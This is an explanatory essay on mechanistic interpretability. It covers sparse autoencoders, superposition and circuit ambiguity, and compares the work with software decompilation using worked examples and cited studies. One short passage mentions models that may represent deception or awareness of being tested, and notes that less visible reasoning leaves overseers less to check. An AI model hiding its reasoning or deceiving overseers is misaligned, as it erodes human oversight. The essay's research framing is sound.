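# Knowing a dictionary versus understanding a program: analogies for progress in understanding language models

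## Features, circuits, and what the analogies are meant to settle

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, examine the numbers inside a neural network to try to explain how it produces its outputs. Today they mainly study language models, which are networks that take in text and predict what comes next. Engineers choose a language model's architecture and train it on a very large body of text, rather than writing its procedure by hand. Training gives them billions of numbers that produce useful behavior, but no explanation of how the numbers produce it.

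Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the historical aim of the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, as breaking a network into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. Researchers have made much more progress on the first part than on the second. They can list many thousands of components in a model, often with a sensible description of each, but they can explain how the components work together only in scattered cases.

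Nobody has a direct measure of how much the second part involves, so people estimate it by comparing it with similar problems in other fields. These estimates matter for deciding where to put effort. Anthropic's team has moved much of its work toward safety problems where it expects results within 6 to 18 months, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable shift at Google DeepMind away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". Judging the comparisons requires some vocabulary, and is easier with a small example in which a complete list of components does not determine the computation.

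### Activations, weights and neurons

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old ones. The last layer's numbers give a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that the network computes internally while processing an input, and it varies with the input. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one activation affects a later one. Training fixes the weights, so they stay the same for every input.

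A neuron is a single unit of the network, with one activation value for each input position. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the incoming activations are 3 and 1, the weights are 0.5 and −1, and the bias is zero. The sum is 0.5, and so is the neuron's activation. If the second incoming activation rises to 2, the sum falls to −0.5 and the neuron outputs zero. Recent language models mostly use smoother functions than ReLU and also contain attention blocks, which carry information from one position in the text to another, but the simple version is enough for what follows.

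### Features and superposition

Neurons are a less natural choice for a list of components than they seem, because many have no single evident job. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers found no subtle property shared by cats and cars that would explain this. Language models have such neurons too, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. These neurons make the weights hard to interpret. As Olah and colleagues point out, if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

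Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a list of weights for several neurons, for instance 0.6 for the first and 0.8 for the second. To measure how strongly an activation points in that direction, one multiplies each neuron's value by its weight and adds the results. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that seems to stand for one concept or property. This definition has to be tentative, because a satisfying one is surprisingly hard to give, as Olah (2022) admits in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. Requiring a feature to be a property that people can articulate leaves out any that people do not understand, while allowing any function of the input makes "car or cat" as good a feature as "car".

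Superposition is the usual explanation for why a network would spread its concepts over directions rather than give each one its own neuron. It is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this happens in very small networks. They trained one to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but when the features were rare, it stored extra ones in directions that overlapped. Overlapping features interfere with each other. With five directions evenly spaced in a plane, a feature with activation 1 also reads as about 0.3 on each of its two neighbors. A small negative bias followed by ReLU can remove this interference, with few errors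 as long as neighbors are seldom active together.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would generalize from toy networks to real ones. Cammarata, who helped to introduce the hypothesis, has since challenged it more directly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that most neurons in recent language models have one main function, so researchers don't need to untangle them first.

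### How a sparse autoencoder makes a dictionary

If features overlap, somebody has to recover them from the activations, and the common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. It is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. The list is the dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give the equations in about their plainest form. Let **x** be the list of activations at some point in the language model. The encoder computes a list of coefficients, one for each feature:

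**c** = ReLU(M**x** + **b**)

Each row of the table of numbers M is the direction of one feature, **f**₁, **f**₂ and so on, scaled to length one, and **b** is a list of biases. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the coefficients:

**x̂** = c₁**f**₁ + c₂**f**₂ + c₃**f**₃ + …

Training adjusts M and **b** to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible over millions or billions of examples:

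L = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + |c₃| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with every coefficient above zero and is weighted by the constant α.

A small example has two neurons and three features, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart: **f**₁ = (1, 0), **f**₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and **f**₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The biases are zero and α is 0.1. If the language model's activations are **x** = (2, 0), their dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, which ReLU turns into the coefficients (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2**f**₁ = (2, 0), which is a perfect reconstruction, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The coefficients (3, 1, 1) would also rebuild (2, 0) exactly, because the three directions add up to zero. But their penalty would be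 0.5, so the loss favors the description that uses fewer features.

The penalty also makes training favor slightly understated coefficients. With a coefficient of 1.95 in place of 2, the error rises by 0.0025 but the penalty falls by 0.005. A worse problem appears when two features are active at once. If **f**₁ and **f**₂ are both present at strength 1, then **x** = (0.5, 0.87), and the encoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right features at half their true strength. Sparse autoencoders depend on features being rare for much the same reason that superposition does.

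Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion samples of activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons and trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features. They studied one dictionary of 4,096 features closely. No person has time to describe that many features, so Cunningham and colleagues adopted a procedure in which a language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a short description, the feature label. The language model then uses the label to predict the feature's activation on other passages, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Scores varied widely among the first five features in one of their dictionaries. The label for the number 5 (with some names and nouns mixed in) scored 0.57 and the one for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, while legal terms scored 0.19 and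 "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, worse than no label. On average, features still scored well above neurons and other directions in the earlier layers, but barely above them in the last layer.

The loss used to train a dictionary includes the activations and their reconstruction, but no term for what the language model does with them next. Bricken and colleagues point out that because the features come from activations alone, their effects on the output can serve as an independent check. Cunningham and colleagues used this kind of check on a feature that is active on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the model's prediction that an "s" comes next, which is consistent with the feature helping the model write "let's" and possessives. But each feature has to be checked separately, and a dictionary can be complete without anyone having done so. Bricken and colleagues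 called decomposition "just the beginning" of the work.

### One dictionary, two programs

The next step after the dictionary is the circuit, a set of features or neurons, and the connections between them, that together carry out a computation. The best early examples come from image networks. Olah and colleagues traced how InceptionV1 detects curves and found that neurons for curves at a given angle draw on simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer, through strong positive weights arranged in the shape of the curve. They then used what they had learned to set a curve detector's weights by hand, and its responses came close to those of the trained one. Optimists hope for this outcome in general. Once the features at both ends have names, the weights between them can be read as statements. Olah and colleagues also mention that the same detectors have many smaller input weights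 whose role they do not understand.

A case with three features shows what the names leave out. Let feature A stand for "the question is about a drug dose" and feature B for "the writer is a doctor", each with activation 0 or 1. Both feed a unit C, and when C is active the model gives a full clinical answer. In one network C computes AND:

C = ReLU(A + B − 1)

In another it computes OR:

C = ReLU(A + B) − ReLU(A + B − 1)

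| A (dose question) | B (doctor) | C in the AND network | C in the OR network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that in all the text anyone has run through the two networks, doctors ask only about doses and nobody else asks about them. Then only the top and bottom rows of the table occur, and C responds identically in both networks. Both dictionaries have the same three entries, and a careful labeler would write "doctor asking about a dose" next to C in each. But when a teenager asks about a dose, one network withholds the clinical answer and the other gives it.

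The example assumes a better dictionary than training would probably produce. A sparse autoencoder trained only on this text would probably merge A and B into one entry, because the sparsity penalty is lower for a single coefficient for the pair than for two separate ones (about 1.4 against 2, if the directions are at right angles). Even the better dictionary does not determine the program.

The weights distinguish the two networks, because the AND network needs one ReLU unit and the OR network needs two, the second with a negative output weight. This is easy to see with three features, but a unit in a real model has thousands of inputs, so researchers more often intervene, which means that they change an activation by hand and observe the effects downstream. What they find depends on the intervention. Suppose A and B are both on, and a researcher switches one off. In the AND network, C goes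 to zero whichever input was switched off, so both inputs show up as relevant. In the OR network, the other input keeps C on, so a researcher who tests one input at a time could conclude that neither matters. If A and B both start off and the researcher switches one on, the result is reversed, because C turns on in the OR network and stays at zero in the AND network. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in general, each kind of intervention recovers one kind of gate completely and misses part of the other, so recovering the whole circuit requires both.

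Even full access to a network may not single out one explanation of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every subnetwork on its own, and 85 reproduced the behavior perfectly. Each of these had an average of 535.8 readings, or ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations, for a total of about 45,500. When they repeated the search on networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer, the median number of readings rose with size from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

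This result is more troubling than the AND/OR example, where the ambiguity came from missing data, because the researchers had every weight and all four possible inputs. It is uncertain how far it carries over to language models, since these were toy networks. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several tasks at once, the number of readings fell as tasks were added, up to four, which gives some reason to hope that networks trained on many tasks allow fewer readings. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that predicts behavior and allows control may be good enough. For some purposes it is, but it is less reassuring when two readings agree on every input so far and the worry is about the next one.

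### Degrees of understanding

"Understanding" a feature can thus mean several things, and arguments about how far the field has come often shift from one meaning to another. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate the questions involved, drawing on neuroscience's experience with selective neurons. The answers to all of these questions depend on measurement, since a different way of corrupting an input, or a different score for the effect, can change which parts of a network look important. Researchers must also choose whether to study neurons, features, circuits or patterns across a whole population, and Hu and colleagues want them to treat that choice as a hypothesis.

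The next question is whether the network represents the information at all. It does if we can read the information from its activations. A dictionary is good for answering this question, and much of what people call progress in interpretability consists of such answers.

A network may not use the information it encodes. Feature B might be clearly readable from the activations even though no later computation depends on it. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and others in which how easily a property could be read from the activations had little relation to its importance for behavior. Researchers can test whether a network uses the information by removing or altering it and checking whether anything downstream changes.

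If switching off a feature changes the output, the feature is causally relevant, but its role is still unknown. Switching B off in the AND network silences C, but this would also happen if B amplified A, or if C added its inputs and acted above a threshold. The effect is also hard to interpret because after researchers disable an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block), later components make up for some of the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. The measured effect therefore combines what the part did with how the rest of the network reacted. To find the part's role, researchers need to state what operation it performs and derive a prediction that distinguishes that account from its rivals. For the gates above, that prediction covers the two rows of the table that nobody has seen.

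Understanding a system also requires knowing how the roles of its parts fit together. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on mice, in which both halves of a motor area show activity that predicts the animal's next movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover by the end of the waiting period. Each half could therefore restore the other, which describing the halves separately would not have shown.

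The last question is what stays the same when conditions change. An account of C that holds for one batch of text or one training run may describe an accident of that batch or run. Evidence collected by Hu and colleagues suggests that more abstract descriptions are often more stable. Algorithms in language models stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, while the components that carried them out changed. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points differed in their individual features but were more consistent in the broader regions of activation space that those features cover. Hu and colleagues allow for returning to earlier questions, since a discovery about organization can lead a researcher to reconsider whether features were the right objects to study.

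The distinctions matter for checking which outcomes a trained system's computation steers toward. A dictionary of features may show that a model represents deception, its own developers, or the fact that it is being tested, but the model's safety depends on how those features combine to select an action, including in situations that no test has covered. The need for such checks is growing because, as Lindsey reports, newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which leaves less for an overseer to read.

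### The argument that the analogies share

Three comparisons dominate the discussion of how much about language models remains to be understood. The first is with decompiling, the recovery of readable code from a finished program. Olah observes that a line such as y = x + 5 means nothing until we know what x and y are, and features would supply the missing names. The second is with neuroscience. Neuroscientists have catalogued for decades what individual neurons respond to, but still cannot explain most of what brains compute with them. The third is with a foreign language, where someone who knows every word in "the dog bit the man" but not the grammar may not know who was bitten.

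The comparisons pull in different directions, but as arguments they have the same build:

1. In some field that people know, they had certain units and lacked the rest.
2. The features of a language model are like those units.
3. Whatever made the rest easy, or hard, in that field is also present in language models.
4. So the remaining work in language models is easy, or hard.

"Remaining work" means what researchers who know a model's features must still find out to explain what the model does. Step 1 is a historical claim, and the soundness of step 4 depends on the steps before it, so steps 2 and 3 are the ones to test.

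Step 2 can fail without anyone noticing. Programmers usually name a variable after what its value is for, whereas a feature label usually describes which text activates the feature. That information did not help in the AND/OR example. Step 2 also assumes that the dictionary lists the right units, which is in dispute.

Step 3 is easier to overlook, because a comparison can hold in most respects but fail in the one that mattered. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) open *Visualizing Weights* with two of the three comparisons. They liken a network's weights to the instructions of a compiled program, and the study of networks to neuroscience. They add that neuroscientists who map which neurons connect would still not know how strongly each connection acts, or whether it excites or inhibits. Researchers studying artificial networks have this information from the start. If neuroscience was slow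 chiefly because it lacked this information, its slow progress is weak evidence about language models, but if the difficulty was working out what a great many interacting parts do together, researchers still face it even with the weights.

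## Decompiling a program whose variables have names

Most software reaches its users as a binary, a file of machine instructions that a processor can run but few people can read. Programmers write the software as source code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into those instructions. Reverse engineers work from the instructions back to source code, often with a decompiler. Olah considers the comparison between reverse engineering and interpretability "quite a deep analogy", and the 2022 essay on variables bases an argument about research priorities on it.

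### Olah's argument

The essay matches the parts of the two problems as follows:

| Computer programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Parameters (the weights and biases) |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Architecture |
| Program state or memory | Activations of a layer |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

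A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10⁹⁴ different texts of only 20 tokens, so nobody can understand it by going through its responses one at a time. Most of these texts are gibberish, and Olah once favored studying just the realistic inputs. He came to think that even those vary far too much, since almost any object could enter a photograph from any side.

People who reverse engineer ordinary software face the same explosion of possible inputs, and they deal with it by reading code. A function that takes three 32-bit integers has 2⁹⁶ possible inputs, or about 8 × 10²⁸, yet a few lines of code can define what it does for all of them. A network's weights are likewise a finite description of everything it does. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights, but Olah argues that a compiled operating system is also very large, and people often manage to understand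 one eventually.

Reading such a description requires knowing what the operations act on. Memory is a long row of bytes, so a reverse engineer has to work out where one variable stops and the next begins, as well as name the variables. This is usually manageable because most bytes belong to a single variable, partly for the programmer's convenience and partly because processors have instructions that operate on whole bytes. Activations have to be divided in the same way. Functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately, which often encourages features to align with individual neurons, but some neurons respond to several unrelated features.

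Researchers can avoid the problem in a few networks. Transformers are the architecture of nearly all current language models, and when one has only attention blocks, researchers can express every operation in terms of the model's inputs and outputs, whose meaning they already know. Most networks don't allow this, so Olah concludes that finding units people can understand is "arguably" the central task.

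If nobody can read an operation without knowing its variables, the variables have to come first, however much work the operations take afterwards. Olah estimates that the whole job is at least as difficult as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, with no standard recipe to follow. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah guessed that any interesting network is probably harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but admitted to knowing little about reverse engineering normal software. The more hopeful use of the analogy, in which most of the work is over once the features have names, is justified only if the operations are then easy to read.

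### One function in three versions

Suppose that a library's software includes a function for charging borrowers who return books late. After compilation and decompilation, it might look like this:

```c
int sub_401A30(int a1, int a2, int a3)
{
    int v4;

    if (a1 <= a2)
        return 0;
    v4 = a1 * a3;
    if (v4 > 1000)
        v4 = 1000;
    return v4;
}
```

The decompiler generated all the names. It named the function after its address in the binary, and a1 and v4 are placeholders. A patient reader can still work out exactly what the function does. It returns 0 if the first input is no larger than the second, and otherwise returns the product of the first and third inputs, up to a maximum of 1000. But nothing in the code suggests that the function has to do with books.

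Real decompiler output is similar. *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023) includes a function in which a commercial decompiler called one variable v29 and another n. The decompiler guessed the name n from the variable's type and the library functions that used it. The programmer had called that variable ip_hdrlen, for the length of an internet packet's header.

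With good names, the library's function is easy to follow:

```c
int late_fee(int days_late, int grace_days, int cents_per_day)
{
    int fee;

    if (days_late <= grace_days)
        return 0;
    fee = days_late * cents_per_day;
    if (fee > 1000)
        fee = 1000;
    return fee;
}
```

If the grace period is three days and the rate is 25 cents a day, the borrower owes nothing for a book that is three days late and a dollar for one that is four days late. Once the grace period has passed, the borrower pays for every day since the book was due, up to a maximum of ten dollars.

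The third version keeps the names and loses the statements:

```c
int late_fee(int days_late, int grace_days, int cents_per_day)
{
    int fee;

    /* statements missing */
}
```

Any programmer could fill the gap with a plausible guess. One is that the library charges only for the days after the grace period. Another is that the grace period ends when the third day begins, so a book three days late already incurs a charge. The table gives the charge in cents under the actual function and both guesses.

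| Days late | Actual function | Charge only for days after the grace period | Charge from the third day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| 4 | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| 60 | 1000 | 1425 | 1500 |

All three programs fit the variable names and give the same result for a book that is two days late. A reader can't infer the ten-dollar maximum from the names, because the number 1000 appears only in the missing statements and has no variable of its own. Similarly, no feature label would mention the bias of −1 that made the difference between zero and one in the earlier AND network.

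It is also much easier to guess variable names from a program's statements than to guess the statements from the names. Chen, Lacomis and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types*, trained a model to name the variables in decompiled code, and it recovered the developer's original name 66.4% of the time. This is possible because a variable gets its meaning from what the program does with it, as Olah also remarks. It also helped that the model could learn from C code on GitHub, where programmers had already named the variables. Nobody has a similar collection of networks with correct names attached.

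### Missing names and missing statements

Chen and colleagues write that decompilers can reconstruct the structure of code by fixed procedures, but that comments, variable names and custom types are "technically impossible to recover" because the compiler discarded them. Programs, including theirs, can only produce guesses at them.

Reconstructing the structure is also hard. Research on the problem began in the 1960s, and *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) reviews 66 studies of it. A traditional decompiler translates the instructions into a simpler intermediate language, maps which blocks of instructions can follow which, infers the types of the data, and arranges the jumps between blocks into familiar constructs such as "if" and "while". This produces statements that a programmer can read, though they are often imperfect because compilation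 also discards types, control structures and the boundaries between functions.

In interpretability the situation is nearly the opposite. Researchers have names for many of the activations but no general way to turn the weights into statements. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) reports "little progress" on how the weights and nonlinearities compute with a network's representations. A dictionary therefore puts researchers closer to the third version of the library's function than to the second. This difference between the two fields matters most for the hopeful reading, which understates the remaining work.

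Olah's answer in the talk was that the images researchers use to illustrate features are "just variable names" and the weights are the code. One unit in an image network detects cars by responding to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, and Olah thinks no simpler explanation exists. If most weights could be read like this, the connection between each pair of named features would be a readable statement, and there would be no gap between knowing the dictionary and understanding the program.

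The car detector is a favorable case because its inputs and output are neurons that already have clear meanings. When researchers have to extract features with a second network, the names belong to that network's units. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that such methods replace parts of the model with simpler functions of a different form, which makes it hard to relate the resulting account to the model's own weights. In software terms, someone has rewritten the program approximately and named the variables in the rewrite. It is then hard to predict what an edit to the original program will do, or how the original will behave on inputs unlike those the researchers studied.

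Bushnaq and colleagues try to take apart the weights themselves by splitting each table of weights into simple pieces that add up to the original. They look for a split in which any one input needs only a few pieces. It must be possible to remove the pieces that input doesn't need, in any combination, without changing the output much, even when an adversary picks the most damaging combination. Using these pieces, they rewrote by hand the part of a model that predicts emotions. This comes closer than a dictionary does to recovering a program's statements, but the model had only four layers and 67 million parameters.

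### Formats that everyone knows

Reverse engineers can also find variables more easily than the analogy suggests. Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering, explained the field's methods to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who published notes from their call in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. The notes describe a "big disanalogy" between the two fields. Software analysts mostly care about how a program represents its inputs, and those formats are standard and easy to find, but finding the representations in a network takes a great deal of effort.

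Yona's example is a program that opens compressed images. Decompressing an image involves floating-point multiplication (multiplying numbers with fractional parts), which is rare in most other code. An analyst who finds a large block of these multiplications, and sees that the image-handling code calls it, can be fairly sure that the block decompresses the image. Neither clue would be enough if the analyst didn't know what programs normally do with images.

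A language model has standard formats only at its two ends, where tokens go in and probabilities come out. Training determined how each layer in between represents things, and no manual describes those representations. The comparison with software understates the work here, because known formats made much past reverse engineering easier. Dictionaries reduce the difference, since an analyst can start from a reliably labeled feature much as Yona starts from an image. Features have probably brought the two fields closer together on this point than on any other.

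Yona also gets help from imagining how the programmer would have approached the task. When several methods might produce the same behavior, an analyst can ask which one a sensible person would have picked. This reasoning doesn't carry over to a neural network, because no person picked its method.

### A program that nobody wrote

People who decompile a program know that readable source code once existed, which gives them a target and sometimes a way to tell when they have finished. Abusabha and Hwang describe a system in which a reverse engineer has succeeded once the recovered code compiles to a binary byte-for-byte identical to the original. In the talk, Olah contrasted this with neural networks, where engineers go directly from a training objective to parameters and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". Interpretability is meant to produce something like source code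 for the first time.

Some networks may have no short, readable program that matches their behavior. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, using small transformers they trained on tasks such as sorting numbers, copying text and recognizing strings with correctly nested brackets. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Their method first translates a network into a program with the same behavior, assuming that one normalization step can be simplified. This program is enormous because it has a separate variable for every path through the network. The method then removes whatever has little effect on the output and, where it can, replaces tables of learned numbers with standard operations. They count the result as a success if it gives the same answers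 as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

A four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string became a program of 16,201,616 lines, which was then cut to three. A one-layer network for the same task became a program of 56 lines, which was also cut to three. Among the tasks on which networks could handle inputs longer than those in training, decompiling worked for all eight algorithmic tasks and for 9 of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). It failed for every network that could not handle longer inputs.

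So a network can contain something like source code that nobody wrote, but it doesn't have to. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to amount to a simple program, because its training data is so varied, although it may contain readable programs for particular tasks. Where it contains no such programs, the decompiling analogy makes the remaining work look too small, because it may be impossible to rewrite those parts of the model as readable code.

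The analogy also understates the work because compilers follow known rules, while training does not follow rules of that kind. To divide a whole number by 10, for instance, a compiler usually produces a multiplication by a large constant followed by a shift of the digits, which is faster. A decompiler that stores this pattern can turn it back into a division. Anyone can collect more patterns by compiling programs they already understand. Abusabha and Hwang describe a tool that does this in bulk, with different constants, compiler versions and settings. Researchers have a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, but the networks it builds mirror their programs by design, and there is no reason to expect the same of trained networks.

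Program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to meet a specification, may be a closer comparison than decompiling. To explain how a network works, a researcher has to propose a program and check whether the network carries it out. Proposing one from examples of the network's behavior is program synthesis, and proposing one from the weights resembles translation between programming languages. Both quickly get harder as programs grow, and translation normally starts from a language with readable statements. Success on small problems can mislead, because nobody needs a neural network for a task whose program a person can easily guess. Most of the tasks that Huang and colleagues decompiled are of this kind.

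Seen this way, the remaining work looks larger than the decompiling analogy suggests, which is probably more accurate. One part of the comparison has weakened over time, because language models can now write and repair programs, and several of the newer decompilers that Abusabha and Hwang review rely on them. Plausible proposals are therefore easier to get, but somebody still has to check each one against the network, since the two wrong versions of the library's function were also plausible.

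In a few respects, networks are easier to study than software. Some programmers scramble their code to defeat analysts, and binaries come from many compilers for many kinds of processor. A network's developers fully know its architecture, which repeats the same few operations. Reverse engineers also have to take a finished binary as it is, whereas researchers can train networks with a simpler structure. OpenAI's *understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes language models trained so that each neuron has only a few dozen connections, in the hope of making them easier to understand. In these respects the analogy overstates the difficulty of the work, although training simpler networks doesn't explain the models that people already use.

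### Modules and branches

If a book is two days late, the library's function returns 0 at its first test, without computing the multiplication or the maximum. Programs have many such branches, and a reader following one case can ignore the branches it doesn't take. Programmers also divide programs into functions, so a reader can understand how the library charges for late books without knowing how it prints membership cards.

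A network runs all its layers on every token, but some of this computation has no effect. When a ReLU neuron outputs zero, nothing after it depends on its outgoing weights. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. If it did, they argue, nobody could separate it into parts. But the boundaries between the parts aren't marked, and they may not follow the visible divisions of the architecture. The pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found in attention layers typically spread over several heads.

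Binaries are also less tidy than source code in this respect. To make a program faster, a compiler may inline a short function, copying its body into every place that uses it, so that the function no longer exists as a separate unit. Abusabha and Hwang describe a tool that learned to recognize these copies but becomes less accurate when several appear in the same stretch of code. Reverse engineers therefore have some experience with this problem, but they usually have many intact functions to work from. How much the analogy understates this part of the work depends on how modular language models turn out to be.

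The evidence so far comes mostly from image networks. In the talk, Olah described an architecture with built-in branches, where one branch held most of the color detectors, another the curve detectors and a third the detectors for three-dimensional shape. Researchers could also find similar groupings in networks without built-in branches by looking at the strengths of the connections. They had not seen such groupings in language models, and Olah suspected that superposition was hiding them by making unrelated computations overlap.

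In the essay, Olah argues that modularity helps people understand networks, but that understanding is only possible if the individual units have meaning. Many people think instead that modularity is the key. For Olah, a program written as one giant function might be difficult to read, but a program whose memory isn't divided into meaningful variables "seems terrifying". Olah adds that interpretable features would provide the ultimate form of modularity, since one could then consider each weight separately, as a connection between two features.

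The reply is convincing about priorities but less convincing about quantity. A person can read the library's function without modules because it has only a handful of statements. If a program has billions of statements, a reader who can understand each one separately still needs a way to avoid reading them all, usually modules. The number of statements also depends on how many features there are.

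### Longer lists and shorter descriptions

Giving a variable a better name doesn't lengthen a program. The second version of the library's function has as many statements as the first. But naming the contents of a network with a sparse autoencoder usually replaces the neurons with a larger number of features. The largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained has 131,072 features for 512 neurons, and it takes 67 million numbers just to record the features' directions. Two layers of 512 neurons each have at most 262,144 weights between them, while two layers of 131,072 features each have about 17 billion possible connections.

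This is a problem for the argument from code, which was that code helps because it describes behavior over a vast number of inputs in little space. The list of weights already does that with perfect accuracy, but people are dissatisfied with it because it is long and unreadable. A dictionary makes parts of the description readable, but it makes the whole longer, and errors in the reconstruction make it less accurate. If the aim is a shorter description and some loss of accuracy is acceptable, one could just as well train a smaller model.

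Supporters of dictionaries can answer that we should measure the length of a description of what the network does with a body of text. Each passage activates few features, and most new passages combine features that researchers have already described, so the description may grow slowly as more text is added. But sparsity alone doesn't guarantee this. A dictionary with a separate feature for every passage would use only one feature per passage, but it would be as long as the text and would explain nothing.

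*Interpretability as Compression* takes up this problem. Training a sparse autoencoder only for accurate reconstruction and sparsity favors extremely wide dictionaries, so the paper treats the autoencoder as a code for sending activations to somebody else and prefers explanations that are both accurate and concise. As a rough example, identifying one feature out of 4,096 takes 12 bits and giving its strength takes perhaps 8 more, so an activation with 20 active features takes 400 bits. With 131,072 features, identifying one takes 17 bits, which brings the total to 25 bits per active feature. The larger dictionary therefore saves space only if fewer than 16 features are active, even before counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself.

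Even a concise code for activations would describe only the variables' values, not the rule that turned one set of values into the next. The names in the library's function left out the same thing. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that interpretability should look for short descriptions but ask what kind of description should be short. Their own method looks for a few simple pieces of the weights, so the description it shortens at least includes the operations.

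The objection would be much weaker if neurons turned out to be good variables. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. If this holds up, researchers can name the units that the weights actually connect, using no more names than there are neurons. Each weight would then connect two named units in the original program instead of in an approximate rewrite. Researchers would still have to find out what the weights compute together.

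## What recovered names do for people reading code

The hopeful reading of the decompiling analogy depends on names making a program much easier to understand. This is easy to test in software, because researchers can change every name in a program without changing what the program does, and then see how well people understand it. They have done this both with names that programmers chose and with names that a machine guessed.

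### The same code with different names

In *Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory*, Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues (2007) showed programmers twelve functions of 8 to 36 lines, without comments or function names. Six were textbook algorithms and six came from working software. Each function had three versions, with single letters, abbreviations or full words as variable names. Participants read one version for a minute or two and then described the function's purpose from memory, and two of the researchers graded the descriptions from 0 to 5. The average grade was 3.10 with single letters, 3.72 with abbreviations and 3.91 with full words. Single letters were clearly worse than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

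The effect varied by function, and only three of the twelve showed a significant difference individually. One of the three finds prime numbers. Its full-word version has a variable called isPrimeNumber, which nearly states the answer, and readers of that version averaged 4.98. Single-letter names did no harm for quicksort, a well-known sorting algorithm, probably because many programmers recognize it from its structure. Of the 128 people who answered at least one question, 80 finished.

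In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson (2017) asked nine professional developers to explain what six functions from popular Java libraries were for. For each function, some developers saw the original variable names. The others started with single letters, and the researchers then revealed the real names in two steps, one for the function's inputs and one for its internal variables. The table gives the developers' times in minutes.

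| Function | Original names | Single letters at first |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse part of a list | 2.5–8 | 7–19 |
| Find the first of several strings in a text | 2–7 | 12.5–22 |
| Extract the text between two markers | 6–15 | 15–18 |
| Repeat a string | 3.5–6.5 | 5–11 |
| Replace certain characters with others | 4.5–10, half of the answers wrong | 8–12, all right |
| Shorten a string by replacing its middle | one wrong answer, and one person gave up after 21 minutes | similar times, all right |

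The original names gave a significant gain in only the first three functions. In the fifth, inputs called searchChars and replaceChars led readers to assume that the function replaces one whole string with another. The sixth has a variable called targetSting (a misspelling of "string") that holds a number. Avidan and Feitelson had not looked for bad names, and did not realize at first how bad these were.

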